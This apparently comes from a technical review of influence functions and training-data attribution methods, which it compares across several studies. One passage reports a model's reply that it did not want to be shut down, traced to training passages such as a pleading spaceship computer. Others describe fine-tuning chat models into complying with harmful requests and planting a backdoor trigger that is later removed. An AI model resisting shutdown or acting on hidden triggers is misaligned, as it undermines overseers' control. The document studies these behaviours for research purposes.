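The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. To calculate $d$, K-FAC draws the next word from the model's own predictions instead of the training text, which makes the left-hand side equal the Gauss-Newton block. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 18 trillion entries, while the two factors have 18 million in total. Inverting the two factors separately is enough to invert the block.

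K-FAC's independence assumption can distort the curvature. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and that $a=1$ and $d=3$ half the time, while $a=3$ and $d=1$ the other half. The true curvature is the average of $a^2d^2$, which is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $d^2$ and gets 25, so without damping its influence estimate is 36% of the correct size. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one, which gives 9 here. The correction takes another pass through the data.

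EK-FAC made influence functions practical for large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of 300 million. They looked at an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared short phrases with the reply but were mostly unrelated to its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared its theme, including a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. But influence scores fell to almost zero when Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of key phrases.

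The researchers did not retrain the model without the spaceship scene to see whether its reply would change. They checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, which stays close to the trained model, and left open how well the PBRF reflects what happens in training. They expected the PBRF to miss some important changes, such as a reorganisation of the model's internal representations. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining text, so they probably missed passages with higher influence scores.

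### Removing a grammatical pattern

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of English text. They studied four grammatical patterns:

- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself"
- words such as "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question
- "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars"
- the word order of questions such as "Which girls ran?"

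For each pattern, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences containing the pattern. They then tested both models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If the full model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability and the filtered model did not, they took this as evidence that the full model had learned the answer from the removed sentences.

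Their main results cover only such pairs. For each pair, they ranked 5 million training sentences by influence on the grammatical sentence minus influence on the ungrammatical one, then counted how many of the top 10 contained the pattern. The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The table gives the results, in percent, for 5.6 billion tokens.

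| Pattern | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, pattern removed | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | below K-FAC |
| "Anymore", "ever" etc. | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | below K-FAC |
| Question word order | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | similar to K-FAC |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |

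K-FAC did best of the three influence methods on every pattern, so modelling the curvature seems to help. Many of the other sentences in its top 10 were related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "himself" to "herself". Ranking sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence alone gave similar results for "there" and question word order, but the other two patterns needed the comparison with the ungrammatical sentence.

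The two accuracy columns show that removing the sentences mattered for the group as a whole, but they are less reliable for individual pairs. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once and shuffled the data separately, so some answers would have changed by chance. If chance were the only cause, about as many answers would change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. After filtering, 354 answers became wrong and 103 became right for reflexives, compared with 191 and 49 for question word order. More than a quarter of the pairs they used for these two patterns may therefore have changed by chance. For each of the other two patterns, only one answer changed from wrong to right.

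The choice of pairs also affects the results. Sindlinger and colleagues compared total probabilities, which favour shorter sentences. When they adjusted for length, the number of usable reflexive pairs fell from 354 to 222, and K-FAC's recovery rate rose from 30% to 46%. For "anymore" and "ever", only 8 of 33 pairs remained, and the rate fell from 51% to 28%. K-FAC still did best on all four patterns.

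### Finding the pattern without measuring its effect

BM25's perfect score on reflexives shows why finding the right kind of data is different from predicting the effect of removing it. BM25 finds sentences containing "himself" because the word is in the query. It uses no information about the model, so it would return the same sentences for a network that had learned nothing. An influence method could also score well by detecting similar sentences, without measuring what any of them contributed to training.

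Two other results suggest that this happens to some extent. If influence scores tracked what the model learned from the removed sentences, they would recover those sentences more often when removal changes the model's answer than when it does not. For reflexives and question word order, the difference was small. The scores also recovered reflexives better for models trained on less text. Yet at 68 million tokens there was no sign that the reflexive sentences had taught the model the pattern, since the filtered model was slightly more accurate than the full one (61.7% compared with 58.1%).

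Recovery rates are also a poor test of scores for individual sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several implementations of K-FAC and EK-FAC on 16 pairs per pattern. One implementation ranked the pattern-bearing sentences quite differently from the others, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75, yet its recovery rate was never more than 6 percentage points below the best. Two rankings that disagree this much can't both be accurate, but counting sentences with the pattern barely distinguishes them. The correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC barely changed the rankings or the recovery rates.

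We can't tell from the filtered models which ranking is better, because they show only the combined effect of removing a large group of sentences, and many different sets of individual scores are consistent with that effect. The scores in this study are also scaled to unit gradient length, so a method's total score for the group can't be tested as a prediction of the measured change.

### Removing facts

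Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues used statements connecting two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and kept those whose entities appeared together in at least 10 training sentences. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in three differently worded statements. For every fact the full model had learned, they removed all sentences containing both entities, as well as sentences containing only one of them unless that entity was very common. They then trained one model on the filtered version of each text collection.

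This removed only about 1% of the sentences, and the models' knowledge changed little:

| Training text | Facts tested | Known with all data | Known after removal | Changed to wrong | Changed to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text, 5.6 billion tokens | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

The filtered models still gave the right answer for more than half of the facts that the full models had answered correctly, even though the sentences about those facts had been removed. They may have inferred the answers from related facts or guessed a common answer. Many other answers changed from wrong to right, which also makes the evidence for any single fact weak. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some of these changes are real effects of removal. For example, once "Warsaw" is removed from the training data, it no longer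 competes with "Prague" as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

In the general text, at most 35% of the top 10 sentences for a fact contained both entities on average, and in Wikipedia at most 26% did. TrackStar did best, and K-FAC was close behind. BM25 did worse than the best influence method because subtracting the score for the wrong answer left it matching little more than the name of the right answer. It did substantially better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. TrackStar's developers had found BM25 better than their own method at retrieving sentences that state a fact.

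These low rates partly reflect a strict definition of success. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities. The filter also removed such sentences when the entity was uncommon, so some of these apparent misses may be among the sentences the filtered model was trained without. Other misses look like real errors, such as the roughly 22% of top sentences that had no main verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Scaling every gradient to the same length probably caused this, because it gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight.

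### Training only on the highest-ranked examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported more pessimistic results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. Llama 2 complied with 90% of harmful requests when 20 of about 250 examples were harmful, and with less than 1% when all were harmless. As a group, the 20 harmful examples therefore caused almost all of the harmful behaviour.

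The influence methods rarely found the harmful training examples. When Llama 2 gave a harmful response, the top-ranked training example was harmful between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, which is no better than picking at random. For Mistral, the range was 10% to 21%. A method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts, without using gradients, found a harmful example at least 96% of the time for both models.

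This is good evidence against using these scores to search for harmful data, but weaker evidence that they misjudge leave-one-out effects. If any 19 of the harmful examples have nearly the same effect as all 20, removing one changes almost nothing, as with the duplicated point in the earlier regression, and an accurate leave-one-out score would be close to zero. Li and colleagues did not retrain without individual examples, which would have tested this directly. With 250 examples, that would take 250 more fine-tuning runs, plus repeats to reduce noise.

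Their retraining experiment instead fine-tuned new models on only the training examples that each method ranked highest for a set of test inputs. On tasks involving emotions and grammar, models trained on examples selected by the influence methods did worse than models trained on examples selected by comparing representations. On simple arithmetic, every method's examples worked about as well as the full dataset. This shows whether a small set of examples is enough to teach a task, but not what would happen if those examples were removed from the full dataset.

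Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures. One is that training may not have converged. Another is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost the same in every direction, which would reduce an influence function to gradient similarity. Their results fit this explanation, because one of the two Hessian-based methods gave nearly the same results as a method with no Hessian. However, their mathematical argument relies on the Hessian having high curvature in only a few directions, which isn't enough to show that damping has this effect. Where the curvature is ten times the damping, the damped inverse is an eleventh of what the argument assumes, and example gradients tend to lie in these high-curvature directions. Their findings may therefore apply more to the two approximations they tested than to influence functions in general.

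Their third explanation is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples and on harmless ones moved the parameters by about the same distance, but only the harmful examples made it unsafe. An influence function, however, also depends on the gradient of the measurement, so two parameter changes of the same length can have very different scores. The loss on a harmful response may still be a poor measure of whether the model will comply with harmful requests, but that is a problem with the choice of measurement.

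### Removing the highest-ranked examples

*DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, includes an experiment closer to the removal effect. Jiao and colleagues planted false facts in a fine-tuning set of 5,473 examples, for instance by replacing "Italy" with "Canada" in half of the examples where "Italy" was the right answer. For testing, they chose questions to which the fine-tuned model always gave the planted answer. They then removed the 10 examples that the attribution method ranked highest for each entity, fine-tuned again and measured the percentage of those questions that still got the planted answer. A lower percentage means that the method found examples that mattered more.

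| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 27.3 |
| Similarity of representations | 13.3 | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0 | 24.1 | 32.5 |
| GradSim | 12.7 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| LESS | 12.4 | 14.8 | 23.0 |
| DataInf | 15.5 | 19.4 | – |
| EK-FAC | 15.5 | 14.8 | – |

LESS is a gradient-similarity method designed for choosing fine-tuning data, and DataInf is a fast approximation to the influence function. DataInf and EK-FAC required too much computation for the largest model.

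Much of the drop from 100% may have nothing to do with which examples were removed. Each entity had about 60 planted examples on average, so even a perfect method that removed 10 examples would remove only a sixth of them. Jiao and colleagues also selected questions that the original model always answered falsely, and a newly trained model would probably get some of them right even with the same data. They did not report the result of removing 10 random examples, which would have measured how much of the drop occurs regardless of the choice of examples.

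The comparison between methods is more informative, but only for large differences. The test set had about 275 questions, and Pythia gave the planted answer to about 9% of them, so its percentages are based on at most about 25 questions. For that model, the gap between LESS and representation similarity amounts to less than one question. The reported averages are over repeated answers from one retrained model, so they don't include the variation between training runs.

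Even so, the experiment gives the clearest evidence that finding relevant data and finding data whose removal matters are different tasks. On the largest Llama model, GradSim and representation similarity each placed about 63% of the planted examples in the top 50. But the model still gave the planted answer 1% of the time after removing GradSim's choices, compared with 20% after removing representation similarity's.

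The contrast was even greater on an older benchmark of true facts, where BM25 could find most of the supporting sentences by matching words:

| Model | Supporting sentences in top 50, BM25 | Same, LESS | Facts still right after removing BM25's top 10 | Same, LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 78% | 17% | 49% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 86% | 17% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 4% | 39% | 29% |

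LESS found far fewer of the sentences labelled as support than BM25 did, but removing the examples LESS chose damaged the models' knowledge more. Counting labelled sentences alone would have strongly favored BM25.

Jiao and colleagues found something similar with toxic data. A classifier designed to detect harmful text was better overall than LESS at finding unsafe training examples. But when they removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained, the models trained without LESS's top 30 gave fewer unsafe responses in all nine combinations of model and test set. The differences were often only a few percentage points.

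Removing 10 or 30 examples at once still doesn't test each example's score. The same change in behaviour could come from one important example or from many that each contribute a little, and the result would be the same if the method had ranked the removed examples in reverse order.

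## Which definition suits which use?

Whether an influence score is wrong depends on what its user wants to know. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues specify an estimand, the quantity that a score is meant to approximate, by three choices: the measurement, the intervention on the training data or its weights, and the training process that turns the changed data into a new model. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters after an intervention on example $i$, and $\hat\theta$ for the original ones, the influence is

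$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(\theta_i)-m(\hat\theta)\big],$$

averaged over any randomness in training. The training process is full retraining for leave-one-out, re-optimisation near the trained parameters for an influence function, and a single training step for gradient similarity.

### How much each choice matters

Li and colleagues varied one choice at a time in a logistic regression trained on 20,000 images of clothing. They ranked 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 1,000 test images and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. A tau of 1 means two rankings put every pair of images in the same order, and a tau of 0 means they agree on half of the pairs.

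The table compares exact removal with exact up-weighting by different amounts. The second column applies when the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, as it usually is.

| Extra weight on the average loss | Equivalent training weight | Kendall's tau with removal | Shared images in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.2 | 0.980 | 94% |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 0.964 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 21 | 0.914 | 79% |
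| 0.01 | 201 | 0.842 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 2,001 | 0.771 | 59% |

Near full weight, the rankings from exact removal and exact up-weighting agree on 99% of image pairs. They differ greatly only when up-weighting amounts to adding hundreds or thousands of copies of an image. For this convex model, the weight derivative would therefore rank examples almost exactly as removal does.

The signs agreed less well. Even with the smallest extra weight, removal and up-weighting gave opposite signs for whether an image helped or harmed in 22% of cases. The same shift for every image could cause this, because it would change signs without changing the order. Reducing the total regularisation penalty after a removal would produce roughly such a shift.

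Changing the measurement had a larger effect. Rankings by loss and by logit (the raw score a model gives a class before converting scores to probabilities) had a tau of only 0.41. Changing the training process from one gradient step to full re-optimisation reduced tau to 0.04, although the two top 5% lists still shared 38% of their images.

In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation (tau) between the effects of removing examples and up-weighting them was close to zero. This is weaker evidence that the two definitions differ, because the network's loss has no unique minimum and re-optimising may add errors.

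### What each use asks for

The purpose has to settle these choices. The table gives a reasonable match for six common uses.

| Use | Measurement | Change to the data | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mislabelled data | Predictions on examples with trusted labels | Slightly less weight on one example | Any that ranks wrong labels highly |
| Explaining one output of one model | That output | Less weight on one example, or none | The same run repeated, or further training |
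| Choosing data for the next run | Performance on the task | Removing or adding a set | New runs, averaged over seeds |
| Crediting data owners | The output or performance that earns the money | Removing everything one owner supplied | Retraining from the start |
| Measuring memorisation | Performance on the example itself | Removing the example and its copies | Retraining from the start, averaged over seeds |
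| Checking deletion | Anything that might reveal the data | Removing all the data to be deleted | Retraining from the start, comparing whole distributions |

### Finding mislabelled data

A weight derivative is enough for finding wrong labels. The scores only have to put wrong labels near the top, so their exact size doesn't matter, and a person can check any suspicious example without knowing what retraining would do.

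Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained an 18-layer network on all 45,000. They ranked the training images by how much each one harmed predictions on 5,000 other images with correct labels. They measured harm using the loss, the logit of the correct class, and the margin between that logit and the highest logit of any other class. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 if all the mislabelled images come first and about 0.2 for a random order. TracIn adds up the products of training and test gradients from several points during training.

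| Method | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

TracIn's average precision rose from 0.349 to 0.602 when it used the logit instead of the loss. The number of mislabeled images among the 4,500 it ranked highest rose from about 2,400 to 3,700. Removing the 4,500 highest-ranked images and retraining improved test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the logit and 1.1 points with the loss.

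The same switch to the logit made the influence function perform worse. If the logit were just a better quantity to measure, it should help every accurate method, so the estimation errors probably depend on the measurement too. This experiment can't separate the two explanations because computing exact effects for each image would have taken too long.

In language models, the choice of measurement can determine which kind of fault a search finds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations, after giving 500 of them a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. Scores based on the answer found the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for scores based on the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss was better for finding the mismatched explanations, with GradSim reaching 0.60,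 compared with 0.24 when it used the answer margin.

They also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 taught the model to answer wrongly when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context, and it then did so 81% of the time. Removing the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest by answer logit and fine-tuning again reduced the rate to 5.3%. Removing the 500 poisoned examples instead reduced it to 5.0%.

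Only about 84% of the examples TracIn selected were poisoned, so roughly 80 poisoned examples stayed in the training data with almost no effect. The effects of the poisoned examples are clearly not additive, so even accurate leave-one-out scores might have missed the backdoor, just as they might have missed the harmful examples given to Llama 2.

### Explaining one output of one model

An explanation of one output concerns a model that already exists. Anyone who can repeat its training can hold every random choice fixed and change one example's weight, as MAGIC does. But people often want to explain a model that someone else trained, when they have neither the training code nor any intermediate parameters. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that one can't measure what an example contributed in that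 case. They propose measuring how sensitive the finished model is to the example instead.

Their reference is further training. Starting from the given parameters, one continues training on all the data and, separately, on all the data except example $i$. If $\theta^+$ and $\theta^+_{-i}$ are the resulting parameters and $\xi$ stands for the random order of the data, the score is

$$a_i=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[m(\theta^+_{-i}(\xi))-m(\theta^+(\xi))\big].$$

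The subtraction removes the effect of the extra training itself. Unlike the PBRF, this reference uses the ordinary training loss. For a strictly convex model trained to its minimum, it gives the same answer as retraining from scratch.

In a neural network, sensitivity and contribution can be very different. Further training starts from the already trained parameters, so it gives no importance to the second example in the earlier two-parameter model.

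The best approximation to further training depends on how long that training lasts. As in the earlier constant-curvature calculation for SOURCE, the effect of leaving out an example hardly depends on the curvature after a few small steps, so the dot product of the training and test gradients ranks examples correctly. After many steps, the effect approaches the influence function's estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and equal gradients, the parameters move equally far in the first step along directions with curvature 1 and 0.01. After 1,000 steps they have moved 63 times as far along the flatter direction, and eventually they move 100 times as far.

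Wei and colleagues found part of this pattern in practice. They tested eight methods on small networks for four tabular datasets, an image classifier and a BERT model for film reviews. For each model, they left out 50 or 100 examples, one at a time, and averaged the results over 100 seeds. First-order methods, which use gradients but no curvature, matched further training well at first on some datasets, but the agreement faded as training continued. For the better influence-function methods, agreement held steady or improved, but it never reached the first-order methods' best level. DataInf is designed to include curvature but behaved like a first-order method.

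Agreement was much lower for the image and text models than for the tabular ones, so none of these methods can reliably replace further training in larger networks. Averaging over more seeds improved agreement, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20 seeds.

In their main comparison, Wei and colleagues subtracted the average result over all the left-out examples, because subtracting the full-data result had left some bias. A score of zero therefore means that an example had an average effect, not that it had none. The length of further training is also left open, and it can change which examples look important. The method requires the original training data, which publishers of downloadable models often keep private.

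### Choosing data for the next training run

The next training run will make new random choices, so its developer needs the average effect over seeds. The developer should measure whatever they want to improve, which may not be a loss. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) choose demonstrations for robots that learn by imitation. They measure the expected return, the average outcome when a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1, because small mistakes can build up and make a robot fail at the task even when it predicts each action in a demonstration well.

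Nobody can differentiate through the physical world, but this measurement doesn't require it. Let the robot attempt the task many times, and write $R(\tau)$ for the outcome of attempt $\tau$ and $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. If $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on one demonstration, the derivative of the expected return $J$ is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\frac{d\log\pi(a\mid s)}{d\epsilon}\Big].$$

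A demonstration gets a high score if up-weighting it makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. An influence function gives the derivative for each action. Agia and colleagues report that training on less than a third of the data, selected by this score, could produce state-of-the-art results on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark.

The scores are used both to remove old demonstrations and to select new ones, but removal extrapolates from the slope at weight 1 down to weight 0, while addition extrapolates from the slope at weight 0 up to weight 1. In the five-point regression, extrapolation predicts only a tenth of the effect of removing the distant point (6, 0). For adding that point to the other four, it predicts a change in $\theta$ of −9, ten times the actual change of −0.9. Scores for old and new data are therefore not on the same scale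 when leverage is high.

### When the learner collects its own data

A set of human demonstrations stays the same whatever the robot learns from it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so an early example can affect which data it collects later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals for such learners. Replay changes one example's weight but keeps the later data as recorded. Recollection lets the changed learner collect new data.

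The two effects can have opposite signs. Rege proves this with a learner that chooses between two slot machines over two rounds. The following example meets the proof's conditions. Machine A always pays, and machine B pays 95% of the time. The learner starts with a 25% probability of choosing A. It chooses A, wins, and raises that probability to 50%. Its update after the second round is much larger, so a win raises the probability of choosing the machine it just played to nearly 100%. The measurement is the final probability of choosing A.

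Giving the first win a weight of 0 leaves the learner at 25% when the second round begins.

| Second round | Chance in the original run | Final probability of A | Same, first win at weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays A, wins | 50% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Plays B, wins | 47.5% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Plays B, loses | 2.5% | 50% | 25% |

Replay keeps the chances in the second column. Removing the first win then raises the average final probability of A by 0.4 percentage points, so the win looks slightly harmful to A's chances. This happens because the update rule gives more weight to a win on a machine the learner was unlikely to choose. With recollection, removing the first win means the learner plays A only a quarter of the time in the second round. The average final probability of A drops from 51% to 28%, so the first win accounts for almost half of it.

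Rege also proves that replaying recorded data can't reveal the recollection effect in general, even if one could replay every possible sequence of later data, because replay doesn't show how a changed learner would alter the data it encounters. One can still estimate the effect by reweighting the recorded outcomes if the learner affects later data only through the actions it chooses, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the changed learner takes no actions that were impossible before.

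When learning rates are small and no action becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible, the gap between the two derivatives shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so replay may be good enough. For a developer planning another reinforcement learning run with large updates, recollection is the relevant one, because the new model will collect its own data.

### Crediting data owners

A data owner's claim to payment depends on what the model would have been like without any of that owner's data. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) defines the importance of a group of images this way for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It measures a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to a generated image. A group gets credit for the image if retraining without that group lowers the bound.

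Retraining once for every group takes too long for large models, so an alternative is to fine-tune the full model to forget each group. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took 2 hours, compared with 208 hours for retraining. The method was also tested on 16 artistic styles with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The table compares each method with retraining.

| Method | Same top class | Rank correlation, all classes | Same top style | Rank correlation, all styles |
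|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a group (GUDA) | 72.7% | 0.27 | 45.6% | 0.24 |
| Adding up scores for single images (DAS) | 71.6% | 0.27 | – | – |
| Visual similarity (CLIP) | 66.2% | 0.25 | 33.8% | 0.12 |

By this standard, visual similarity is a poor basis for payment. It picked a different top class from retraining for a third of the images, and a different top style for two thirds. Adding up single-image scores did almost as well as forgetting whole groups, with a gap of 1.1 percentage points, or about 23 of the 2,048 generated images, but it took 17 times as long. Group effects may not be additive, but in this test that rarely changed the top class.

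The low rank correlations are a bigger problem for a payment scheme. A method that often finds the main contributor may still divide a payment unfairly among ten owners. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because Murata and colleagues retrained only one model for each missing class or style.

The starting point of retraining also affects who gets credit. For the styles, every retrained model started from the same pretrained version of Stable Diffusion. A style therefore received credit only for what fine-tuning added, not for similar pictures the model may have learned from during pretraining. Removing one owner's work at a time gives almost no credit to either of two owners whose work is interchangeable, a problem that Shapley values address.

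### Measuring memorisation and checking deletion

A model has memorised an example if it does well on that example only because the example was in its training data. To measure this, one retrains the model without the example and tests the new model on it. Averaging over runs distinguishes memorisation from random variation between runs.

The weight derivative is a poor substitute, since a completely memorised example has almost no loss or gradient. Further training has a similar weakness, because a model may keep what it has memorised for a long time after the example is removed. Leave-one-out can also miss memorised text that appears more than once, so all its copies have to be removed together.

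Checking deletion requires a stricter comparison. The model should be indistinguishable from one that never trained on the data, so agreement on an average or on one chosen measurement isn't enough. An influence function or a Newton step may help adjust the parameters, but the test is whether the adjusted models have the same distribution as retrained ones.

Murata and colleagues use their forgetting procedure to estimate which groups of training examples mattered. They warn that it does not guarantee deletion and is unsuitable where removal must be verifiable. The procedure named the same top class as retraining in 73% of cases. That agreement is useful for attribution, but it doesn't establish that the procedure removed the class's influence from the model.

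When a learner collects its own data, even full retraining may not remove all of a deleted record's influence. If the record affected which actions the learner took next, it also affected the data collected afterward. Retraining on the remaining log removes the record's direct effect but leaves this indirect one. Removing both would require collecting the later data again.
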